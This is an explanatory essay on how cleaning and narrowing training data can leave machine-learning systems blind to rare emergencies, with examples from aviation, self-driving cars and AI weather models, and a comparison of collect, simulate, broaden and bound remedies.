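# Does training only on clean domain data leave systems blind to rare emergencies?

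## What counts as clean data and as a rare emergency

Machine learning systems derive their behaviour from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Engineers use machine learning, or want to, in fields where a mistake can kill people, such as aviation, driving and severe weather forecasting. Nearly all the examples available in those fields come from uneventful days, when aircraft land safely, cars stay in lane and rainfall is normal. Engineers also usually clean the records before training, which tends to remove whatever looks odd. The finished system may therefore fail to recognise an engine failure or a child running into the road, because its training data contained almost nothing of the kind.

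This concern covers several problems, because "clean", "rare" and "blind" can each mean at least three things. A remedy for one combination of meanings may not help with another.

### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a correct answer, such as a photograph with the label "cyclist", or a minute of an aircraft's positions with the position it reached next. According to machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the algorithm passes the examples through the model, a cost function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that difference. The algorithm repeats these steps many times.

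The training loss is normally an average over all the examples, so common cases dominate it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 examples are routine, one is an emergency, and the model's errors start out the same size on all of them. Reducing the routine errors by 1% then lowers the average about ten times as much as getting the emergency perfectly right. The emergency counts no more than any routine example unless an engineer gives it extra weight.

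In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found an example of this in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings that researchers use to compare planning systems. By their count, 73.9% of it is driving straight ahead. They tested a planner without cameras, which received only the car's own motion and a turn command. Its planned path over the next three seconds was on average 0.35 metres from the one the human driver took. Two camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres. When the researchers fed VAD blank images, its object detection collapsed but its planning score barely changed. The camera-free planner did hit the kerb more often than UniAD (2.93% against 1.59%), but the usual scores did not count kerb hits. These were research models from 2023, and nobody was proposing to use the camera-free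 one on a road.

### Three things people call cleaning

Removing errors is the least controversial kind of data cleaning. Much flight research relies on ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their own position, and the recordings are full of gaps and garbled values. *FlightPatchNet* (2024), which presents a model that predicts an aircraft's path a short time ahead, cuts the recordings into runs of 100 consecutive points with nothing missing, then checks how far each value lies from the average. It discards any run that contains even one outlying value.

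That removes many transmission faults. But the rule flags unusual records, which are not always wrong. An aircraft that is actually descending dangerously fast can fail the same check as one with a garbled altitude, and an aircraft whose transponder cuts out in an electrical fault may be removed along with other incomplete records. The rule also misses some errors. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use the word "inlier" for a wrong value that falls within the normal range, for instance because someone mixed up the units. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation in machine learning, makes the more general point that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training.

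Limiting the data to one field is a different operation. *ASCENT* (2026), another flight-path predictor, uses a public set of airport recordings called TrajAir. TrajAir excludes corrupted and duplicated points, but it also excludes every aircraft above 6,000 feet or more than 5 kilometres from the ends of the runway. A record of an aircraft at 7,000 feet can be valid and still fall outside the task. Limits like this reduce variety by removing other places, other aircraft and, if taken far enough, everything outside aviation.

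The remaining kind of cleaning keeps only normal operation, or only successful performance, and throws out records that are both accurate and on topic. In *Big data-driven prediction of airspace congestion* (2023), researchers trying to forecast how many aircraft would be in a sector of airspace found whole days with unusual counts. They scored each day by its distance from the trend and rejected every day that scored above the mean, without investigating the causes. A threshold at the mean will always reject something, however ordinary the data. If a storm had emptied the sector on one of those days, a controller would badly want a forecast for a day like it. People who teach robots by demonstration must also decide whether to keep the failed attempts that accumulate as they record. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) proposes a way to pick out the useful failures and learn from them.

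Clean domain data is training data limited to one field and filtered to remove errors, oddities or abnormal operation. In practice, limiting and filtering overlap. In *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems*, Wang, Lucic and colleagues (2020) prepared tracks of arrivals at Las Vegas for a model at MITRE, an American research organisation. They left out helicopters, because the work concerned commercial and general aviation, and removed any track with features that experts considered abnormal. After training on the remaining tracks, the model flagged 9.5% of the arrivals in January 2018, at an airport with roughly 20,000 arrivals a month. Helicopters made up 42% of the flagged tracks.

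The flagged tracks that the MITRE team thought notable included both data faults and risky operations. Their example of a risky operation is an aircraft that apparently climbed to 51,000 feet without leaving a service facility at Van Nuys Airport, and the experts thought it might have been a transponder test. So even specialists looking at a single track could not be sure whether it showed a real event or an error. The team wanted to detect unusual tracks, and a detector for that purpose is meant to be trained on normal ones. But they also recommended using it to clean flight data automatically, and if analysts drop everything it flags, a model trained on the remaining data will learn nothing from the flagged tracks.

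Some aviation datasets include anomalies as well as normal flights. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) uses 16,000 recorded final approaches that include three labelled kinds of anomaly, in flaps, path and speed.

### What makes an emergency rare

A rare emergency is an uncommon event in which a wrong or late response can cause serious harm. In EASA's aviation guidance, foreseeable conditions include normal, non-normal and emergency operation, so emergencies are not excluded for being rare.

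Some of these events do appear in the data, but rarely. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) tested anomaly detectors on 20,000 airline flights that included 61 go-arounds, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Go-arounds are among the milder events, since pilots practise them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual situations. Software picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total.

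Other events are new arrangements of familiar things. In Tech Brew (2026), Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives a more dangerous example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, and stay put at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round. Nobody can collect all such arrangements, since a hundred familiar objects already make 161,700 different groups of three.

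Some events are missing from the data altogether. Koopman compares this to a lottery, where a sample of a million tickets is very unlikely to include the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million. Enough tickets would eventually include it, because the prize still belongs to the process that produced the sample. But if all the driving took place in a warm city, more miles there would not add a frozen road. EASA uses "out of distribution" only for the second case, in which the new data comes from a different distribution than the training data. Why the examples are absent makes no difference to the model, though, so it is more useful to call an input out-of-distribution whenever it is unlike anything the training data made likely.

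An event can also be common in the world but rare in the data. Kaakai and colleagues imagine a machine-learning component for take-off whose operating domain (the stated conditions in which it is designed to work) stops at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed on take-off, so if nobody thought of them when writing the requirement, an ordinary departure will be entirely new to the component. For this reason, Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an "edge case", however often it occurs on the road. Others use the term for an extreme value of one measured quantity, or for any unusual situation that needs special attention from designers. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that much of the literature uses it interchangeably with "corner case". Rare cases are also not always hard. A car may brake correctly for the first sofa it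 encounters, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that some rare cases are easy even if they never came up in development.

The long tail refers to the many kinds of event that are each rare but together not negligible. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng) argues that people use the phrase loosely and that the shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because the difficulty comes from dangerous events being rare and driving having an enormous number of variables. That may be right for learning any one event, but the shape matters a great deal to anyone trying to solve the problem by collecting more data, as a calculation by Koopman (2018) shows. Suppose a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, and every kind of surprise is equally common. If there are 100 kinds, a billion miles of driving will produce each about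 ten times, and engineers can fix them one by one. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same billion miles will reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those will leave the car almost exactly as dangerous as before.

### What "blind" can mean

In the simplest sense, being blind to an event means failing to detect it. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included no rain or construction zones.

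A system can also detect everything in the scene but misjudge what is going on, and better cameras would not fix that. Software that mistakes the construction worker's sign for a fixed one has detected the person, the pole and the sign, but will still drive into the roadworks after stopping.

A system may also judge the situation correctly but have no suitable response. Emergencies sometimes call for actions that would normally be wrong. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that goes partly off the road to avoid an emergency, a manoeuvre that a common scoring method for planners penalises heavily. A whole fleet can also lack a suitable response. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on power cuts: knowing how to stop at one dead traffic light is "table stakes", and the harder question is what happens when all the lights go out. Records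 of routine success seem especially likely to leave systems without suitable responses, because they contain few recoveries to learn from.

EASA's glossary similarly distinguishes situation awareness, which covers perceiving and understanding, from decision-making, the choice among possible actions. The two are hard to separate in some newer systems. End-to-end driving models map raw sensor data directly to driving actions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the older design, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, is easier to interpret and debug. After a crash, it may not be obvious whether an end-to-end model failed in situation awareness or in decision-making.

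### Five flights in a million

Take one million recorded flights and an emergency that occurs once in 200,000 flights. The expected number of examples is the number of flights times the chance per flight:

1,000,000 × 1/200,000 = 5

Five is an average. If the emergencies are independent, the actual count roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, and the chance of finding two or fewer is about 12%.

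EASA defines a data set as representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they will be in use, and as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operating domain. A data set of a million flights with five emergencies can be representative, but it is much less likely to be complete, because those five examples would have to cover every aircraft type, phase of flight and kind of weather in which the emergency might happen.

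If an engineer drops the strangest 0.1% of the records, that removes 1,000 flights, two hundred times the number of emergencies. A real emergency is likely to be among the strangest records, so all five could easily be removed. Dropping 1,000 flights at random would have only about a 0.5% chance of losing any of the five. More frequent events are also less likely to be lost entirely. At the rate in the airline data above, a million flights would include about 3,050 go-arounds, and the filter could remove no more than a third of them, even if it removed nothing else.

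Restricting data to a narrow domain can do as much damage as filtering it. A developer who keeps only 20,000 flights from a single airport should expect 0.1 examples of the emergency and has a 90% chance of having none.

None of these losses would show in the average. A model that got every routine flight right and failed in all five emergencies would score 99.9995%. The final test might not reveal the problem either. *FlightPatchNet* used an ordinary split, with 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If someone split the million flights at random in the same proportions, with all five emergencies still in the data, the test set would have a 59% chance of containing none of them.

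## Four views on preparing a system for events it has hardly seen

Suppose an engineer has a million recorded flights but only five examples of the emergency she is worried about. She can look for more real examples (Collect), make artificial ones in software (Simulate), train the model on material from outside aviation as well (Broaden), or limit where the system operates and leave the emergency to something else (Bound). Each option has serious advocates.

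Few people hold only one of these views. Liu and Feng propose three remedies for self-driving cars, which correspond roughly to Collect, Broaden and Bound, and they recommend combining them. Waymo searches its driving logs for rare events and also generates such events with a model trained on videos of all kinds. People disagree mostly about which remedy a safe system must have. The answer affects how money is spent and how much it matters that the training data was narrow and clean.

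### Collect: find the rare events and make them count

Liu and Feng call the combination of rare dangers and countless variables the "curse of rarity". Routine examples often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods for rebalancing data only work at ratios below about a thousand to one. The problem also grows as systems improve, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Their first remedy is to gather more rare events and give them far more weight in training, perhaps even training on them alone.

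Builders of long-tail datasets collect real examples of rare events. Xu and colleagues sorted Waymo's logs into 11 categories, including construction zones, debris, special vehicles and cars cutting in. They searched the logs with hand-written rules and language models that can interpret images, and published 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, about half of them for training. The best argument for real data is probably that it includes events few people would think to list as hazards, such as the flock of birds and the falling scooter in this dataset.

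Tesla has proposed a method called shadow mode, which Liu and Feng describe as finding rare events by comparing human driving with what the software would have done. The method is attractive because nobody needs to define danger in advance. Liu and Feng add that Tesla has published no details.

Liu and Feng acknowledge that defining danger is the weak point. What counts as a rare event depends on the task, and there is little theory on how best to use such events after finding them. Koopman is much more pessimistic. He thinks the industry spent a few tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He also doubts that more examples always fix a known failure, and cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

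One such failure might be due to bad examples or a badly run effort. But if engineers repeatedly added hundreds of good recordings of an event and their systems kept mishandling it, that would be strong evidence against Collect. It would also count against Collect if entirely new kinds of failure kept appearing at the same rate however large the collection grew.

### Simulate: practise what nobody can record

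Waymo argues that some emergencies are too rare to record in useful numbers and others are too dangerous to stage. Its World Model therefore generates artificial camera and laser-sensor data for events, such as a tornado, that the company calls "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality".

Researchers who work on self-play go further and argue that recordings are the wrong material, even when they are plentiful. In self-play, a model trains in simulation with copies of itself acting as the other participants. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, contrast this with behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human driving. If a cloned driver drifts 20 centimetres too far left, the recordings contain little about how to get back, because good drivers are rarely in that position. The model's next action is slightly worse, which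 takes the car somewhere the recordings cover even less well, and the errors compound. More recordings of good driving would mostly add examples of cars in the right place. Rowe and colleagues conclude that the flaw is intrinsic to cloning and that more data will not fix it.

In a simulator, by contrast, the learner experiences the results of its own mistakes and can practise recovering from them. Copies of the learner drive the other cars, so the traffic changes as the learner does and produces dangerous interactions that hardly ever appear in human driving logs. This argument seems particularly strong for emergencies, which tend to push a vehicle into positions that routine driving never reaches. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took the idea to an extreme, with a driver trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and no human driving.

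Generated scenes and self-play miss different events. Software generates a tornado only if someone thinks to ask for one. Self-play produces situations that nobody asked for, but only from elements already in the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues represented every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle, so their simulator could keep producing near-collisions but could not produce a flooded road.

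Researchers working on self-play acknowledge some of its limits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, and they write that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the result. They also think recorded driving might still help. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions" incompatible with people, and they add 30 minutes of human driving to prevent this. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies, meant eventually for the streets of Tartu in Estonia, that ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A system that learns among copies of itself may well come to expect cooperation that a panicking driver will not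 provide.

Koopman expects generated scenes to help with some unusual combinations but not to be enough, because the generator is also a statistical model with limits. Liu and Feng point out that realistic dangerous scenarios are hard to build because dangerous events are rare, and that many existing methods can produce only short scenes with few moving objects.

A fair test would compare two systems that were identical except that one had practised a simulated emergency thousands of times. If that system handled the real emergency no better than the other, it would have learned only about the simulator.

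### Broaden: bring knowledge from elsewhere

Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. Their lessons don't include a sofa on the motorway, but they already know what a sofa is. Supporters of Broaden hope that a model trained on enormous amounts of text, images and video will apply similar knowledge to driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of models that combine vision, language and driving actions, describes them as particularly promising in rare and ambiguous situations because of their broad world knowledge.

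Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, suggest how broad training might help with unusual cases in medical imaging. A specialist model learns what a polyp usually looks like in its training set, and has no other knowledge to use when a polyp looks different. A generalist has learned about objects, boundaries and textures from a far wider range of images, and can use what they call "common sense" to produce a rough but plausible answer.

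Broaden is the view most at odds with training only on clean domain data. On this view, restricting a model to one field, however carefully, removes knowledge it would have relied on in a rare emergency.

Koopman tells of once seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. Driving datasets are unlikely to contain that scene, but anyone who knows about dogs and leashes can work it out. Supporters of Broaden would hope for a model that could do the same. But Koopman thinks that machine learning has no common sense and is "uneven at best" at faking it, and he wants humans on call.

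Companies that build on general models also train them on specialised data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, starts with a vision-language model and trains it to explain its driving decisions. NVIDIA concedes that models reasoning in free-form text struggle to generalise beyond their training, especially in ambiguous rare cases. Their explanations tend to advise caution without specifying what the car should do. NVIDIA therefore adds more specialised data, in which each explanation links a specific decision to something already visible to the car. Zhang and colleagues likewise concede that specialist models are better at fine detail, such as tracing blood vessels in the retina. Liu and Feng raise the common concern that language models make things up.

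The Broaden view would look wrong if a specialist with the same amount of field data matched the generalist on rare cases. Researchers would have to choose those cases without looking at either model's results, because any rival looks good on a set of the specialist's worst failures.

### Bound: limit the system and plan for its failure

Supporters of Bound accept that a narrowly trained model will fail outside its experience, and they try to limit the harm when it does. Engineers have long treated dangerous machinery this way. In a lecture, the machine-learning researcher Dietterich (2025) sets out the traditional steps. Engineers define what the system is for and where it will operate, divide that domain into scenarios, and look for the hazards in each one. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, decide how to reduce it, and specify a fallback. In his example, another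 car cuts in from the left on a motorway. The hazards are leaving the road or a collision at the front, rear or side, and the countermeasures include keeping a minimum distance and slowing down when another car overtakes.

An operating domain is usually a list of conditions. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, it can include limits on place, weather, time of day and traffic. The original text, since amended, covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in predefined car parks. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, suggests starting with something like a low-speed taxi in a small, thoroughly tested area, and adding conditions as new tests show that they are safe. In aviation, EASA similarly asks for evidence that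 a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", and Kaakai and colleagues, who include engineers from Thales and Airbus, have tried to define such domains rigorously for learned components.

As a safety argument, the domain has three premises:

1. Inside the domain, the system is safe enough.
2. The system stays inside, or notices in time when conditions have left the domain.
3. When that happens, the fallback is safe enough.

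A simple model shows how much depends on the last two. Let *p* be the chance per hour that conditions leave the domain, *d* the chance that the system notices, *s* the chance of harm when it notices and uses its fallback, and *u* the chance of harm when it carries on unaware. The extra risk per hour is then

*p* × [*d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *u*]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conditions leave the domain once in 10,000 hours and the system detects this 99% of the time. Suppose also that the fallback causes harm in 1% of cases and carrying on causes harm in 50%. There would then be about 1.5 harmful events per million hours, about 1.0 of them from the fallback. Perfect detection would still leave about two-thirds of the harm, so a good detector does not make up for a mediocre fallback.

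Weather forecasters cannot stop working during a heatwave, so their fallback is a different model. In *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), the statistician Sebastian Engelke argues that neural networks perform poorly beyond the range of their training data, whereas a model based on the laws of physics can still be reliable in conditions nobody has observed. The KIT researchers and their partners recommend running both kinds of model in parallel, and also suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data.

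A driverless car's fallback is usually to stop. The European Commission defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A remote operator may then help, for instance by confirming a manoeuvre, but may not drive the car. Guidance for the United Nations rules on driverless vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, does not specify where the car should stop. It might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or find the nearest parking spot, with very different consequences for anyone behind it.

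Koopman considers remote help essential for robotaxis outside highly constrained conditions, and says it has four requirements. The car must detect when it needs help. The assistant must understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds or longer, and must have enough time and control to fix the problem. The company must also keep the assistant's mistakes acceptably rare, since the car cannot be expected to catch them. Koopman calls detecting the need for help "far from a solved problem". Dietterich (2025) concedes in another lecture that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

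A more basic problem with premise 1 is that a developer can exclude snow, motorways or night driving from the domain, but not a child running into the road or a lorry catching fire, because these happen on approved streets in approved weather. The European Commission recognises this by including unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability among the "critical scenarios" a system must face. A written domain can also miss gaps in the data. For example, the description "city streets in daylight" would not have revealed that a perception system had hardly ever seen yellow clothing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system, and nobody has that for a large neural network in open traffic. So Bound needs at least one of the other remedies to deal with emergencies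 inside the domain.

Regulators have nevertheless put something like Bound at the centre of their rules. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires a system to perform at least as safely as a competent human driver. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says that manufacturers would also have to describe the operating domain, including roads, weather, lighting and other road users, but that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds.

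The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the domain. On that definition alone, a car could handle rare emergencies worse than a human and still pass if its routine driving were sufficiently safer. Whether that is acceptable is partly an ethical question, but approval would not prove that a system can handle emergencies.

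The Bound view would fail by its own standards if most serious failures happened inside the declared domain, while the system was confident but wrong. It would also fail if stopping often caused harm, or if developers had to set the limits so narrowly that nobody wanted the service.

### Where the views part

The views differ on five factual questions. The table gives the answer each view requires or suggests. Some entries follow from a view's logic but go beyond what its holders have written.

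| Question | Collect | Simulate | Broaden | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can models extrapolate to cases more extreme than their training data? | Not reliably, so find real examples | Not reliably, so generate the extremes | Better than specialists can, thanks to general knowledge | No, so let physics, rules or people take over |
| Does curation harm rare cases? | Removing oddities harms them; selecting and weighting them helps | Less than it seems, since practice can replace lost examples | Yes, especially restriction to one field | It does little harm if the domain matches the data that remains |
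| Does data from outside the field transfer? | A little, but not enough to replace examples from the field | It can help to build a simulator; pure self-play needs none | Yes, most of all where field data runs out | Perhaps, but not dependably enough to remove the limits |
| Do simulated events prepare a system for real ones? | Only when they stay close to recorded events | Yes | Yes, if general knowledge makes them realistic | Somewhat; they are also useful for testing |
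| Is stopping safe? | Not always, so the system needs examples of better responses | Not always, so it must practise alternatives | Not always, so it should work out what the scene requires | Usually, if it notices in time and stops in a suitable place |

The most important question is how well models can extrapolate from a few examples. If they could do it well, five examples of an emergency might be enough, and most of the disagreement would be settled. Collect, Simulate and Bound all assume that models can't, at least not reliably enough when lives are at stake.

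The answers may also depend on what the system is blind to. General knowledge seems most likely to help it recognise a strange object or make sense of a scene, whereas simulated practice seems better suited to teaching it how to recover from a skid. Evidence that Broaden improves detection would therefore be weak evidence about whether the same system could respond.

Whether stopping is safe depends heavily on the field. A car can usually stop, though it may block an ambulance. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, so its fallback must be able to fly it through the emergency.

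## Whether a model can extrapolate from ordinary weather to extreme weather

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to testing extrapolation. Meteorologists have decades of global records and can measure a hurricane's strength with one number, the air pressure at its centre. Researchers can therefore remove every hurricane above a certain strength from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test it on stronger hurricanes.

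The model could plausibly predict strong hurricanes, because the same physics governs weak and strong ones. If it has learned from weak hurricanes how wind, pressure and moisture affect one another, those relationships might still hold in strong ones.

### Training without strong hurricanes

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is an AI model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats the process on its own output. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Hurricanes and typhoons are both tropical cyclones, which meteorologists rank from Category 1 to 5. The lower the pressure at the centre, the stronger the storm.

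The researchers made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

- the full data
- the data without any snapshot in which pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, and 25% of the snapshots
- the data without an equal number of randomly chosen snapshots, spread over the seasons in the same way, but with every strong storm still included
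- the data without snapshots of strong storms in the tropical Western Pacific
- the data without snapshots of strong storms in the tropical North Atlantic

The random removal matters because each snapshot covers the whole globe, so removing a hurricane also removes that day's weather everywhere else. A model might then do worse simply because it had a quarter less data. If so, the model trained on data with random removals would do worse too.

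Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so the researchers trained five models on each of the five training sets. Each model took about a week to train on four high-end graphics chips. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that counted as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set.

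The models trained on the full data and those trained on data with random gaps did about equally well. Both forecast the storms' strengthening fairly accurately, although their forecast storms tended to be too weak. The models trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day, while the storms were still no stronger than those in the training data. As the real pressure approached 988 hPa, the forecast strengthening slowed sharply, and the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa.

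These models went about 8 hPa beyond their training data, but they needed to go at least 18. No forecast reached the lowest pressures of the real storms. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The forecasts were worse when the researchers started them a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa. The input then already contained a strong hurricane, but the models trained without strong storms forecast that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Nearly all forecasts from the models trained on the full data, or on data with random gaps, had Lee reaching Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

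Those forecasts would not have alerted a meteorologist, because they described a plausible, moderate Category 3 storm. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem either, because the models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of Category 5 storms. A developer could have removed a quarter of the training data, including every dangerous hurricane, and seen almost no change in the scores normally reported.

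Sun and colleagues also checked whether the models had failed because they didn't obey the physics of hurricanes. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *g* is gravity, *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *r* is the distance from the storm's centre, *V* is the wind speed around the centre, and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side is the combined outward effect of the circular motion and the Earth's rotation.

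Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, models trained with strong storms produced forecasts that violated this balance as noticeably as those from models trained without them. Yet the models trained with strong storms predicted Category 5 storms much better. They seem to have succeeded because they had examples of the right strength, and did not need to learn the balance. If so, forcing a model to obey the balance might not fix its blindness to strong storms.

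The experiment covers only one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation and say that some other extremes may be learnable from weaker examples. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) gives some reason to suspect that the FourCastNet family is especially prone to the limitation. It tested several AI models on a 2017 California storm, with conditions altered to represent a future climate. The FourCastNet design and a close relative lost almost all of the effect of the change within 24 hours.

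*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for another kind of model, a rainfall generator. It could still produce storms in the most extreme range after its developers withheld such storms, including Hurricane Harvey, from training. But the developers set the generator to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere, which is harder and is the task that matters for a warning.

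### Learning from storms in other places

Models whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did much better. Whether that ocean was the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, they forecast that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. The Western Pacific result is more impressive because that ocean accounted for about half of the strong storms in the data. On 3 of the 13 test storms there, the models did about as well as those trained on the full data. They did worse on the other 10, perhaps just because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

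This surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a model could easily have learned that very low pressure happens only in the Atlantic.

The training data without strong hurricanes still contained plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help the model forecast strong hurricanes. The two kinds of storm work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from warm, moist air that rises and releases heat as its water condenses, and their strongest winds are close to the centre. Storms at middle latitudes get their energy from temperature differences between large masses of air, and they can have very low pressure without especially strong winds. The training data therefore included pressures of 970 hPa, but not in combination with the wind and heat patterns of a strong hurricane.

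In their study of a flood, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish two abilities. They use "extrapolation" for forecasting an event stronger than any similar event in the training data, and "translocation" for applying what a model learned from an equally strong or stronger event somewhere else. The two can look identical to anyone who checks only the local records.

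Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. ERA5 averages rainfall over a much larger area, and its highest 12-hour figure for the storm in the region around the city was 60 mm. The highest figure for that region in the training data of the AI models GraphCast and AIFS was 33 mm, but five days ahead both models forecast more than 50 mm, in the right place and at nearly the right time. Eight days ahead, GraphCast forecast over 40 mm.

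The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere that were as wet as Dubai's, with a maximum of 126 mm, so the model was extrapolating only relative to Dubai's own records. Even around Dubai, the wind from the south and the humidity each had precedents, but the region's records had nothing like the two together, so the amount of moisture moving north was unprecedented there.

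To test whether GraphCast relied on storms elsewhere, Sun and colleagues trained it further on data that capped rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai region at 30 mm per 12 hours and left the Dubai region's records unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai fell from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and the low-pressure system correctly, and its accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

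This is good evidence that the original forecast depended on rain that had fallen in other places. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the cap left the storms in the data but gave them false rainfall totals. From the extra training, GraphCast learned that even a very moist storm produces no more than 30 mm. A model trained without such storms would not have learned this false limit. Retraining GraphCast from scratch with the storms deleted would settle whether it can extrapolate, but the researchers judged that too expensive.

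They had another reason to doubt extrapolation. The five heaviest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023 each brought about 90 to 100 mm of precipitation in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included even wetter storms. A model that has trouble with the rarest events in its training data seems unlikely to do well on events more extreme than any it was trained on.

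Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. Neural networks tend to learn large, smooth patterns more easily than small, sharp ones such as heavy rain. A third model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead. Its training data was the same in both cases, so the low five-day figure must be due in large part to smoothing. Sun and colleagues accept that smoothing could also have hidden some real ability to extrapolate.

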